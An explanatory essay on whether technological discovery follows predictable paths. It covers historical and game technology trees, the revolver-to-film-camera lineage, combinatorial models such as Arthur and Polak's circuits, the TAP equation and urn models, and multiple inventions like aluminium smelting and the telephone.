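# Technology Trees and Human Innovation: Does Cumulative Discovery Follow Predictable Paths?

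## What a technology tree is and what could be predicted about it

A technology tree is a diagram that links each technology to the earlier ones it came from. For example, it links the hourglass to glassblowing and the motorcycle to the bicycle. Game designers draw such trees to control what a player may build next, and a few enthusiasts have drawn them to record how real inventions came about. If every technology grows out of earlier ones, someone who knew the existing tree well enough might be able to predict how it will grow. But it may be that people can see the links only after a technology has been invented.

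The technology tree comes from *Civilization*, a British board game that Hartland Trefoil published in 1980. Sid Meier used it in his 1991 computer game of the same name, and strategy games have kept it ever since. Players invest in research, and each technology they finish makes others available. In *Technology Trees*, Ghys compared four of the later games and interviewed their designers. In *Civilization IV* (2005), the compass requires both iron working and sailing, while animal husbandry requires either hunting or agriculture. Rules like these exist so that players can plan, but they make the history less accurate. Ghys followed one chain of requirements from mysticism through philosophy, nationalism and plastics to robotics. The game's lead designer, Soren Johnson, told him that earlier versions had put the alphabet and writing in the wrong order, because a people can have writing without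 an alphabet, as China did.

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer in Montreal, set out to build a technology tree based on real history. When he described this "historical tech tree" in the magazine Asterisk, it had over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links. By July 2025 it had 1,919 technologies and 2,239 links (Downes 2025, *Historical Tech Tree*). Fortier-Dubois gave the latest figures, 2,250 technologies and 3,000 links, in a New Books Network interview, *The Universal Tech Tree*, about a year after the tree's May 2025 launch.

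### Why the tree is not quite a tree

Technologies have several parents, whereas each branch of a true tree has only one and never rejoins another. Fortier-Dubois traces the electronic computer back along two lines. One starts with silk and runs through the punch cards that controlled looms, Charles Babbage's calculating engines and Herman Hollerith's tabulating machines. The other starts with the Geissler tube, a glass novelty of the 1850s filled with gas that glowed when a current passed through it, and runs through the thermionic diode of 1904 to the rest of electronics.

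Such a diagram is more accurately called a directed acyclic graph. A graph is a set of points with links between them. "Directed" means that each link is an arrow, here from the earlier technology to the later one. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, which the dates guarantee because no arrow runs backwards in time. Real technologies do form loops. For example, engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers. The diagram avoids these loops by showing successive versions as separate points or by leaving them out.

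Even a complete and correct graph of this kind determines only part of the order in which technologies appear. Suppose C requires both A and B, but neither A nor B requires the other. Then the order could be A, B, C or B, A, C. If C had ten independent prerequisites, they could arrive in 3,628,800 different orders.

Fortier-Dubois's list is far from complete, and its ratio of links to technologies gives a rough idea of how much is missing. A strict tree has just under one link per technology. His list had about 1.1 when he wrote for Asterisk and, after further work, has about 1.3, so the average technology in it has little more than one recorded parent. Close study of any single invention tends to reveal many parents, so the ratio is probably low because the list is unfinished.

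### From the revolver to the film camera

In his favourite example, Fortier-Dubois traces the film camera back to the handgun. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Jules Janssen, who inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who likely inspired Thomas Edison.

In 1874, Janssen wanted to time the moment when Venus touched the edge of the Sun's disc. Astronomers needed this measurement to calculate the Earth's distance from the Sun, and earlier observers had tried to make it by eye and failed. *Jules Janssen's photographic revolver* (Observatoire de Paris, 2013) describes how the device turned a ring-shaped plate one forty-eighth of a circle at a time, stopping it for an exposure at each step, and so took 48 pictures in 72 seconds. One of the pictures was supposed to catch the contact, but the astronomical results were disappointing.

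Marey built a photographic gun in 1882 to capture the wingbeats of birds. It was about the size of a hunting rifle, with the lens in the barrel and a clockwork that the trigger released. It took 12 pictures a second, each exposed for 1/720 of a second, according to Väliaho's *Marey's Gun*. Janssen's plate and shutter had moved separately. Marey fixed the plate to one of the shutters so that they stopped and started together, which cut the revolving parts from three to two and made the instrument faster, according to Numerabilis' *The fusil photographique (2)*. Edison and his assistant William Dickson followed with their film camera, the kinetograph, in 1891.

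The link from Janssen to Marey is well supported, because Marey acknowledged the debt in print. The link from Colt to Janssen is less certain. Fortier-Dubois states it as fact, as does the French theorist Paul Virilio (Virilio (2003), in *Film neznamená vidím, nýbrž letím*), but Colt does not appear in the Observatoire de Paris account of the instrument's origin. There was also a practical reason to use a revolving plate. Photographers had only glass to work with, and according to *Living pictures*, an 1899 history of the subject, they used it in circles because a circle gave the longest series of images.

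Fortier-Dubois also wrongly writes that nobody had used revolving components in photography or astronomy before Janssen. The Science Museum Group's *Thompson's Revolver Camera* describes a pistol-shaped camera of 1862 with a circular glass plate that made a quarter turn after each of four shots. The museum has no doubt that Colt's gun was the model, although it knows very little about Thompson. John Herschel had described a clock-driven photographic cylinder for recording daylight as early as 1840, according to *The Graphic Method*, a chapter of *Black Light*. If Colt's idea reached Janssen, it may have come through Thompson.

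The link between Marey and Edison is a bigger problem. By the time they met in Paris in 1889, Marey had stopped using the gun. In 1888 he had replaced the glass plate with a roll of paper film and built a mechanism that held the strip still behind the lens for each exposure. Numerabilis' *Chronophotography and the inorganic (3)* says Edison borrowed from this later machine. So although the connections between the people hold up reasonably well, the revolving plate, the one thing Colt could have contributed, was gone from the design before it reached Edison.

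Edison had other sources too. The photographer Eadweard Muybridge visited him in February 1888 and proposed combining his picture projector with Edison's phonograph. The first experiments in Edison's laboratory put tiny photographs on a cylinder modelled on the phonograph's. According to the Library of Congress essay *History of Edison Motion Pictures*, Marey's example and a new material, celluloid film, got the project out of that dead end. The film came first in sheets from John Carbutt and then from the Eastman Company, whose film Dickson bought in large quantities.

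Film and the revolver both contributed to Edison's machine, but film was a prerequisite and the revolver only an inspiration. A prerequisite is a technology or piece of knowledge without which inventors could not have made the later one in the form it took. An inspiration only gave somebody the idea. We can tell them apart by imagining the earlier invention missing. Without Colt's revolver, people would still have tried to photograph motion in sequence. In 1861 Henri du Mont patented a French device, which did not resemble a revolver, that carried ten or twelve plates past the lens one at a time. Edison's machine, however, could not have existed without flexible film. *Living pictures* states that a flexible, transparent film with a more sensitive coating was the only thing missing in the years before Janssen, and that photographers had to wait about twenty years for it. The qualification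 "in the form it took" matters because Marey did record motion on paper, but paper would not have worked in Edison's viewer, which shone a lamp through the film.

The historical tech tree puts both kinds of link in the same diagram. Its own description, reprinted in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, lists "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations, and so on". Combining them is reasonable for a history but seriously limits the tree's use for prediction, because a prerequisite would constrain any rerun of history, whereas an inspiration may depend on who happened to meet whom.

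### How the choices tidy the history

Anyone who draws such a tree has to decide what counts as a technology. Fortier-Dubois defines it as knowledge that people created on purpose, for a practical end, and embodied in something physical. He concedes that there are exceptions, such as the hardening of rubber by vulcanisation, which was a lucky accident. The definition excludes democracy, business models and political events, so the tree omits many causes of invention. For example, British and American engineers experimented with radio-controlled aircraft during the First World War, but the tree can show only the aeroplane and the radio as precursors of the drone, not the war. This makes technology seem to have developed more independently of outside events than it did.

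Game designers also choose different technologies to include. Ghys found that the four games he compared shared on average only about a third of their technologies with one another, though all the designers were drawing on the same human past. Monotheism was the only entry in all four. None of the games included any textile technology, although one of the two lines to the computer in Fortier-Dubois's tree begins with textiles.

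A technology tree also depends on how finely its maker divides technologies. Fortier-Dubois generally gives a technology its own point if it has its own Wikipedia page and offers a new capability. This reduces decades of small improvements and failed attempts to a single point. For example, the light bulb appears in 1879, with the first practical versions by Edison and Joseph Swan, even though it had many precursors.

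Inventions are also hard to date. Inventors made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, reinvented it in 1962, and used it in practical displays in 1968. The tree usually uses the date of the first practical version, but people can disagree about which version that is. By that rule the bicycle, the motorcycle and the automobile all date from 1885, but only if "bicycle" means the modern safety bicycle, "motorcycle" excludes the steam-powered ones of 1867, and "automobile" excludes the electric ones of 1881. Other definitions would change the order in which the three appear.

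The tree also leaves out two things that matter to whether the path was fixed. To save space, it usually shows only the first of several independent inventions, with exceptions such as writing, and so omits some of the best evidence on the question. It also includes only the routes that people actually took. Because historians have only one run of history, they cannot simply tell from the record whether another route would have led to the same invention, whereas a game designer can specify that either flight or artillery leads to rocketry.

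### Four different predictions

A stepping stone is a discovery that later makes another possible, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Scotch tape, invented in 1930, was used in 2004 to extract graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Recombination is making a new technology by putting existing ones together, as the Wright brothers did when they drove their propellers with a bicycle chain. The adjacent possible is everything that people could make next from what exists now. In the graph, it is the set of missing technologies whose prerequisites are all present. In 1874 it included a camera that took a series of pictures on glass, but not Edison's film camera. Nobody can list the adjacent possible without knowing the prerequisites of technologies that do not exist yet.

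Predicting how the tree will grow could then mean four different things, and success at one is no guarantee of success at the others.

The first is the order in which technologies appear. Somebody in 1874 who understood the problem could have said that film would have to come before the film camera.

The timing of an invention is harder to predict. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. Older hourglasses may have existed and left no trace. If there were none, people had the most obvious ingredients for an hourglass for about 1,300 years before making one, and nobody could have predicted the date from a list of prerequisites.

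Rate means how fast a technology improves. Janssen's instrument took one picture every second and a half, and eight years later Marey's gun took twelve a second, an eighteenfold gain. Lit Hub's *Did Thomas Edison Disappear His Most Significant Rival in Inventing the Kinetograph* quotes Edison telling a newspaperman that the kinetograph took 46 a second, a further gain of less than fourfold. These three machines had different purposes, so they don't establish a trend, but they show what a forecaster of rates would measure.

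The remaining question is whether anyone could predict a technology's descendants, or what it will lead to. Janssen foresaw a next step fairly well. Väliaho quotes him remarking how interesting it would be to photograph a wing in a series of positions, which Marey went on to do. The descendants of the Geissler tube would have been harder to predict. It began as a curiosity, and its line of descent includes X-rays, the discovery of the electron, television and the vacuum tube. Fortier-Dubois writes that the next big technology cannot be extrapolated from his tree, and he told New Books Network that solutions to unsolved problems are unpredictable "by definition". Janssen's remark suggests that this is too strong for the next step, though it may well be right for much later ones. Fortier-Dubois's claim also has no bearing on whether order or rate can be predicted.

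One of two opposing views in the debate is that the technology tree is fixed and people only discover it. In this view, nature and the available tools determine what can be invented next, and if one inventor misses an invention, another will soon find it. The AI company Mechanize has defended a version of this view in an essay.

On the other view, nobody can foresee which discoveries will lead to something important, because they often look irrelevant to it beforehand. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman add that aiming at a distant goal can steer a search away from the steps that lead there.

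The claim that the tree is fixed and the claim about stepping stones are partly compatible. The first is mostly about the order and timing of discoveries, while the second is mostly about the later technologies a discovery leads to. A path could be fixed even if the people following it couldn't foresee it. The claims conflict over whether different early discoveries would have led to different technologies, or to much the same ones by another route.

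## Mathematical models of invention by combination

Several economists, physicists and biologists have built models in which new technologies arise by combining existing ones. Researchers can run a simulated history repeatedly to see what recurs, which is impossible with real history. One of these models constructs working devices, so it can show which inventions appear and in what order. The rest mostly count inventions, which makes them easier to solve but limits their results to how many inventions there will be, not which ones.

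### Circuits built from circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist Brian Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak used logic circuits as their technologies, because a computer can work out exactly what any circuit does. They usually started with a single component, the NAND gate. It has two inputs and one output, each either true or false, and the output is false only when both inputs are true. They also gave the program a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers. Each need was a truth table listing the correct output for every possible input.

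At each step, the program randomly chooses up to 12 components from the gate and the circuits it has already kept, and wires them together at random. It keeps the new circuit if it comes closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing one but is simpler, which roughly means it has fewer parts. Later steps can use the new circuit as a single component. The new circuit also replaces the one it improves on wherever that one was in use.

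Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, test two 4-bit numbers for equality and combine eight inputs in various ways, though not all in the same run. An 8-bit adder appeared in fewer than 64,000 steps when Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those they considered useful for addition. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. In his book, Arthur says that several runs produced 8-bit adders but doesn't mention the shortened list (Arthur, in *An Experiment in Evolution*).

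Even so, blind search would practically never find an 8-bit adder. A circuit with the adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs has more than 10^177,554 possible truth tables, and only one of them is correct addition. The program reached the adder through simpler circuits that it had kept because they met simpler needs.

Arthur and Polak tested this by removing one need from the short list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, as in each column of a sum on paper. The program then failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Yet the full adder was not strictly a prerequisite. With it back on the list, some runs found the 2-bit adder first, using circuits that the program had kept because they came close to a full adder. Finding the 2-bit adder depended on having some need that made the program keep partial solutions.

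The same simple circuits emerged in different orders in different runs. Negation, which turns true into false, is a simpler function than implication, whose output is false only when its first input is true and its second is false. Yet in some runs implication came first, and the program used it heavily as a building block until circuits with fewer components displaced it. Arthur reports that, as a result of the varying order, the program often built complex circuits from different parts. He compares this to a world in which people discover iron before bronze and make the same artefacts out of iron. Different complex needs went unmet in each run.

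The model supports predicting that simple circuits will generally precede the complex ones built from them, but not the exact sequence. It gives little support to predictions of timing. Long quiet periods ended when a key circuit appeared and several others quickly followed, and nobody could have predicted when that would happen. The circuit with the most descendants also varied from run to run.

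The runs arrived at many of the same circuits, but this is weak evidence for a fixed technology tree because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves. In real history, many needs come from earlier technologies. Nobody needed petrol stations before there were cars, and a different early history might have produced different needs. The needs on the list were also unusually orderly, since a large adder is made of repeated small ones. When Arthur and Polak substituted random truth tables, the program often could not find circuits that matched them.

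A short list of related needs led the program quickly to a complex circuit but left it with a narrow range of components, while a long and varied list produced a broader range but slowed progress towards any particular circuit. Even the long list set targets for the program, whereas novelty search keeps results simply because they are new.

### The adjacent-possible equation

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who introduced the idea of the adjacent possible, published an equation for it in 2018 with the economist Roger Koppl and two colleagues. It is known as the TAP equation, after the "theory of the adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, use a version that comes to this when written out term by term:

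$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \mu M_t + \alpha_2 \binom{M_t}{2} + \alpha_3 \binom{M_t}{3} + \dots + \alpha_{M_t} \binom{M_t}{M_t}$$

- $M_t$ is the number of different items in existence at step $t$, and $M_{t+1}$ is the number one step later.
- $\mu$ is the fraction of items that drop out of use at each step.
- $i$ stands for the number of items that go into a combination, which is 2 in the first of the $\alpha$ terms, 3 in the next and so on.
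- $\binom{M_t}{i}$ is the number of different groups of $i$ items that one can choose from $M_t$.
- $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of those groups that yield a new item in one step. It usually falls as $i$ rises, because larger groups are harder to combine.
- The dots stand for the terms in between, so that the equation covers groups of every size from a pair up to everything at once.

Some versions start the sum at $i=1$, so that people can also make a new item by modifying a single old one.

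Suppose that only pairs combine, that 1% of pairs succeed at each step and that nothing drops out of use. Ten items make 45 pairs, which yield 0.45 new items per step. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49.5. Ten times as many items therefore yield 110 times as many new ones per step.

Starting from ten items and allowing fractional items, the total is about 18 after ten steps and 69 after twenty. It passes 1,500 at step 25 and a million at step 27. Growth is slow at first because there are few pairs to try. It speeds up under the same rules because each new item adds as many new pairs as there are items already. The doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

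If items can combine in groups of any size, the number of possible groups grows even faster. Each new item at least doubles that number, because it can join every existing group to form another. Cortês and colleagues start with two items, assume that every combination succeeds, and get 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38 items in successive steps.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, made the process random and worked out a case with ten items. In each step, a single item had a 1% chance of giving rise to a new one, a pair had a 0.01% chance, a triple had a 0.0001% chance, and so on. The explosion came after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12, so someone who knew the success rates could usually predict its date to within about 10%.

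But Cortês and colleagues conclude that for a forecaster who sees only the curve, it is "essentially impossible" to predict the timing of the explosion until it is under way, because the earlier curve shows no sign of it. A wrong guess about the success rate can also throw the forecast off by thousands of steps. In one of their cases, which starts with two items, the explosion takes 85 steps if 1% of combinations succeed and 7,800 steps if 0.01% do.

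The outcome is uncertain when items can be lost. When Steel and colleagues let 1% of items disappear per step, seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. With ten items, a run gained about 0.105 items per step on average and lost 0.1, so early growth or decline depended on chance. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

A less obvious assumption is that the same groups can try again at every step. In the pair example, the original 45 pairs yield 0.45 items in the first step and another 0.45 in the second, as if people could keep inventing new things from the same two components. Suppose instead that 1% of pairs yield one new item each and the rest never yield any. Ten items then yield about half a new item in total, and growth stops. On average, the number of items grows without limit only if there are more than about 50 at the start.

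In *Towards a physics of evolution*, Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner found a similar threshold in a model with a finite list of possible goods and a random table of which pairs produce which goods. Depending on the number of productive pairs and initial goods, growth either stalls or continues until nearly every good on the list exists. Recombination therefore produces explosive growth only if enough combinations work and people can keep finding new ones.

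The TAP equation can predict the rate of invention if its assumptions hold, and the timing if someone can measure the success rates in advance. It can't predict the order in which inventions appear or which later inventions descend from them, because all items in the equation are interchangeable.

### Fitting the curve to history

The number of tools and goods grew very slowly for most of human existence and then rose sharply. The TAP equation produces this pattern, but so do other processes, so the match is only weak evidence for the equation. Steel and colleagues concede that the rise in world economic output could also come from a rate of invention that stayed low and constant until outside factors, such as mass production and international transport, raised it.

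In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) fitted a curve for pairwise combination to the recent part of a US patent record that ran to 2010. In the best fit, the number of patents became infinite in 2027. No patent office can grant infinitely many patents, so the real count must depart from such a curve at some point. Solé and colleagues also note that choosing which part of the record to use is far from simple. During the Industrial Revolution, the number of new patents per year rose roughly in proportion to the number already granted, and in the following period it rose only with the square root of that number. Neither period matches pairwise combination, in which it would rise with the square.

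Solé and colleagues then add aging to their model. If old inventions become unusable quickly enough, growth accelerates at first and later becomes linear, even though inventors still combine pairs. This curve and the explosive one look alike early on, so a good fit to past data isn't enough to determine which one innovation follows.

### Diamond's objection that the inventor is missing

Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues made much stronger claims for the equation in *Explaining Technology* (2023), where they called the Industrial Revolution "inevitable". The economist Arthur Diamond disputes this in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), arguing that they fitted a curve and then presented it as an explanation. They set the chance that a plausible combination succeeds in a given period at 0.0006, and he finds no evidence for that number except that it helps produce the right shape. They also ruled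 out combinations of five or more goods. Diamond points out that even a simple pencil has five basic components: wood, paint, graphite, a brass ferrule and an eraser.

The pencil is a weak counterexample because complex goods can arise in several small steps, with a maker joining some parts first and adding the others later. The limit of four also made little difference in Steel and colleagues' simulations, where the explosion came at about step 250 with the limit and 242 without it. Diamond's objection to the success rate is stronger. If researchers choose the rate so that the curve bends around 1800, the bend is not evidence for their theory.

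He also objects to how Koppl and colleagues connect the equation to economic growth. They treat the number of different goods as equal to the stock of productive knowledge. But Henry Ford's assembly line greatly increased output by making identical cars, and the iPhone replaced Diamond's phone, music player and camera with one object. In both cases knowledge grew without increasing the variety of goods.

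Diamond's main complaint is that the equation leaves out inventors, entrepreneurs and the institutions they work under. Its success rates are constants, but he thinks they depend on patents, regulation, funding and the persistence of particular people. If he is right, a society with worse institutions might wait many times longer for its industrial revolution, since lowering the success rate a hundredfold in the example above delayed the explosion from step 85 to step 7,800. The equation also cannot explain why the industrial revolution happened first in England, because it does not distinguish between places.

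Diamond supports his view with stories of inventors and entrepreneurs such as George Stephenson, Wilbur Wright and Steve Jobs. Such stories can show that a person mattered to a particular invention, but they cannot show that there would have been fewer inventions overall without that person, because somebody else might have made the same thing or something equally useful.

Other modellers have noticed the same gap. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of TAP in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work. Korhonen and Kasmire, in *Adder*, write that one weakness of existing simulations is the difficulty of including rational or partly rational search. Arthur and Polak admit that engineers rarely combine components at random.

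### An urn that fills with new colours

Another model of the adjacent possible leads to a very different growth curve. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, represent the things that could happen next as coloured balls in an urn, and history as the sequence of colours that somebody draws from it. The urn starts with $N_0$ balls, all of different colours. Two rules apply to each draw:

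1. Put the ball back together with $\rho$ more balls of the same colour.
2. If the colour has never come up before, also add $\nu+1$ balls of brand-new colours, all different.

The first rule makes familiar things more likely to recur. The second makes each novelty open up further possible novelties.

Let $D$ be the number of distinct colours drawn after $n$ draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds $\nu+1$, a net gain of $\nu$, so there are $N_0+\nu D$ undrawn colours with one ball each. The urn holds $N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho n$ balls altogether. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is the first of these numbers divided by the second. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible*, work out what this means for long sequences:

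- If $\nu<\rho$, $D$ grows in proportion to $n^{\nu/\rho}$.
- If $\nu=\rho$, $D$ grows in proportion to $n/\log n$.
- If $\nu>\rho$, $D$ grows in proportion to $n$.

With $\rho=2$ and $\nu=1$, for example, $D$ grows as the square root of $n$, so it takes a hundred times as many draws to get ten times as many colours. This result depends on the second rule. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but don't lead to others. In Hoppe's urn, the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

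Novelties therefore arrive at a steady rate at best, and usually at a falling one, whereas in the TAP equation they can explode. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because time in the urn model is measured in draws, not years. If the total number of draws doubled every decade, the total number of distinct colours in the square-root urn would still grow by about 41% per decade, which is exponential growth. Forecasting inventions per year from the urn's law would require a separate prediction of how many attempts people will make.

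Tria and colleagues compared the urn with records of words in texts, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags users attached to files. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the length of the record, with an exponent below one. Novelties also came in clusters. Someone who discovered one song by an artist tended to play others by that artist soon afterwards, and the clustering was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the records. An extended urn, in which a draw makes related colours more likely to come next, reproduced the clustering.

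None of the four records is about technology. Many of the novelties were new only to the person concerned, such as an old song played for the first time, which is very different from inventing the transistor. Tria and colleagues present technology as a possible extension and say that the model leaves recombination itself in a "black box".

The growth law also does not depend on some of the urn's details. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) describes a version that adds a different number of copies when a colour is new but has the same long-run exponent. This makes the forecast of the total more robust, but a good fit is then weaker evidence of how novelties arise.

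### The best component now and the best one later

The TAP equation treats all items as equally useful, but real components differ in usefulness, and their ranking can change as an inventor acquires others. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) model an inventor who has a basket of components and a fixed list of the combinations that work. The inventor can make a product only when all of its components are in the basket. They define a component's usefulness as the number of products the inventor can make that contain it. Their formula implies that, for products with $c$ components, average usefulness grows with the number of ways to choose the other $c-1$ components from the rest of the basket. Average usefulness therefore grows linearly with the basket's size for products of two components, and roughly with the cube of its size for products of four.

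In a hypothetical case with 20 possible components, component A belongs to six two-component products and component B belongs to 40 four-component products. An inventor who has five components including A can make an average of 1.3 products that use A, while an inventor who has five including B can make only 0.2 that use B. With 15 components, the averages are 4.4 for A and 15 for B. B overtakes A between nine and ten components, although the set of possible products stays the same.

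The best component to acquire first may not be the best one to have later. Discoveries could therefore lead to important technologies without seeming important at the time, even if the technology tree were completely fixed. An inventor could try to project each component's future usefulness from the products it already appears in, but someone with five components would probably find that component B appears in none, leaving no basis for a projection.

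The same applies to treating a finished combination as a component. In an example using the letters a, b, c and d, Fink and Teimouri made "ad" a component. This raised the expected number of words 3.2-fold for someone who drew one component at random and 1.6-fold for someone who drew two. It lowered the number for someone who drew three or more, because the extra component took up space that a more useful one could have filled.

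Fink and Teimouri then counted how often it helps to turn a combination into a new component, using data on English words, recipes and medical drug combinations. Among groups of two to five components that already occur together in some product, about 3.4% of the letter combinations helped, compared with 0.015% of the ingredient combinations and 44% of the drug combinations. They describe the fraction as small in general, but the fraction for drugs is not small. In each field, at least 96% of the combinations that helped were complete products rather than fragments. This supports the idea that people build new technologies out of whole existing ones, although the word data leave out letter order, and words and recipes are only rough proxies for machines.

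### Predicting the total but not the inventions

A model can predict the number of inventions well without predicting which ones occur. In the pair example, 100 items make 4,950 pairs, each with a 1% chance of success. The number of successes will usually be within about seven of 49.5. But if 49 pairs succeed, they could be any of about 10^118 equally likely sets.

Steel and colleagues counted how many later items descended from each item in one run of their model. Most items had few descendants and a small number had very many, in a fairly regular pattern. No item in the model is better than any other, so some had many descendants only because they arrived early or by luck. A real history with a few hugely influential technologies could therefore look much the same whether or not those technologies were special.

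Prediction also gets harder the further ahead we look. Tria, Loreto and Servedio compare the adjacent possible to a child learning to talk, whose first word is much easier to guess than her hundredth. Similarly, Fink and Teimouri point out that next year's technologies will come partly from today's, but those of the year after will come partly from technologies that don't exist yet.

The total is only this predictable if no single invention has much effect on it. That holds in the pair example because every success adds one interchangeable item. It fails in Arthur and Polak's simulation, where a key circuit could set off a burst of others and a missing one could hold up progress for a million steps. If real technologies are more like those circuits, a forecaster needs to know something about particular inventions even to predict the total. Predicting which combination will come next also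 requires data on the components and how people use them, such as patent records of what inventors have already combined.

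## Independent invention and isolated societies

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history, as Arthur and Polak reran their simulation, and getting the same outcome each time. The closest substitutes are inventors who made the same thing without knowing about each other, and societies that developed without contact with each other. The strength of this evidence depends on how separate the inventors or societies were.

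### Lists of multiple discoveries

A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is one that two or more people or groups make independently. Francis Galton wrote in *English Men of Science* that simultaneous discovery was "notoriously frequent" among patents. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples (count also given in Next Big Idea Club, *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*). The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and sunspots, which four observers discovered in 1611. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed (quoted in Kelly 2010).

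Most of the list is science and mathematics. Only the last 13 entries are mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the steamboat, though a couple of dozen others are also technologies, many of them electrical. The distinction matters because nature constrains discoveries more than inventions. Anyone who pointed a telescope at the Sun in 1611 could see the same spots, but two engineers with the same problem may build different machines.

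The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, put the number of recorded multiple discoveries in the thousands. He hypothesized that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, are the exceptions that need explaining (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). One explanation for singletons is that rivals give up when they hear that someone else has already made the discovery. The career of the 18th-century chemist Henry Cavendish gives this some support. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of his discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other people made them again. They could not have learned of the results from him, so the evidence that they worked independently is unusually strong.

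The trouble with the hypothesis is that almost any singleton could count as a multiple that publication cut short. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy raises a simpler objection, that the lists show that multiples happen but not how often. To work that out, we would also need the number of singletons, and nobody compiles lists of those.

Scientists have also sometimes reached the same error independently, as Merton acknowledges. The 1922 list includes Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken for the theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which anatomists later abandoned. How nature works can't explain why two people reached the same error, but a shared education might. Shared education may also explain some of the agreement on ideas that turned out to be right.

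### Aluminium in 1886

Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, made a few small globules of aluminium in a woodshed on 23 February 1886. Paul Héroult applied for a French patent on the same process on 23 April. Hall was 22 and Héroult 23, and neither knew of the other. Kelly puts the two discoveries within about a month of each other. The recorded dates are two months apart, but Hall's is for a laboratory success and Héroult's is for a patent application, so we can't tell from them how close together the discoveries were.

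Aluminium oxide is cheap, but it melts only above 2,000 °C, which makes it very hard to split with an electric current. Hall and Héroult both dissolved it in molten cryolite, a mineral of sodium, aluminium and fluorine that melts at about 1,000 °C. A current through the mixture splits the oxide, and liquid aluminium collects at the negative electrode. Smelters still use this process. The two inventions match about as closely as multiples ever do, although Héroult's early commercial work was on alloys of aluminium and copper, while Hall wanted to produce the pure metal.

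Hall and Héroult had much in common before their discoveries. In 1854, Robert Bunsen in Germany and Henri Sainte-Claire Deville in France had each made aluminium by passing a current through a molten chloride, which was also a multiple discovery. Batteries made the method too expensive, so Deville turned to a chemical process that used sodium. Héroult read Deville's book on aluminium as a schoolboy. Hall heard about the problem from his chemistry teacher, Frank Jewett, who had studied in Germany. By the 1880s, dynamos were supplying large currents cheaply. Hall used batteries, so the discovery did not require the dynamo, but without dynamos few people would have had a reason to look for an electrical process.

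The case is good evidence about timing. It took 32 years to get from Bunsen and Deville's experiments to a cheap electrical process, and then Hall and Héroult each found one in 1886, soon after electricity had become cheap enough to make it economical. The case is much weaker evidence that there was no other route to cheap aluminium. Also in 1886, the chemist Hamilton Castner patented a cheaper way of making sodium, and a British company used it to produce aluminium by an improved version of Deville's process until electrolysis undercut it. Without Hall and Héroult, aluminium would still have been available, but at a higher price.

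### The telephone in 1876

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for what became the telephone. On the same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention. The key idea in both documents was to send speech by making a current rise and fall with the sound waves, instead of switching it on and off as a telegraph did.

Bell and Gray both came to the telephone from the same problem. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages along one wire at once, and each man tried to do this by giving every message its own musical tone. In Bell's version, the harmonic telegraph, a reed at the receiving end would respond only to the tone it was tuned to (MIT OpenCourseWare). A voice is a mixture of tones, so sending several tones down a wire is close to sending a voice. The two men shared a technology, a set of customers and most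 of a line of research, so it would have been more surprising if only one of them had thought of the telephone.

Their transmitters were less alike. In Gray's, the voice moved a rod in a liquid and so changed the resistance of the circuit. Bell's drawings showed a membrane that moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet, though he also mentioned varying the resistance. Yet when Bell first got intelligible speech through a wire, on 10 March, he used a liquid transmitter much like Gray's, although commercial telephones did not use one. The similarity led to a long-running suspicion that he had learned of Gray's design from the Patent Office, whose examiner gave contradictory sworn statements about it. Historians still disagree, so one of the most famous multiples may not have been fully independent.

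The lawsuits may also have exaggerated how alike the two inventions were. Western Union had bought the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company until 1879, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, notes that later litigation reached the Supreme Court and filled an entire volume of its reports. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, explains that scientists can share the credit for a discovery but inventors can't share it in the same way. Gray's backers therefore had a reason to argue that his caveat described the whole telephone, regardless of how closely it resembled Bell's machine.

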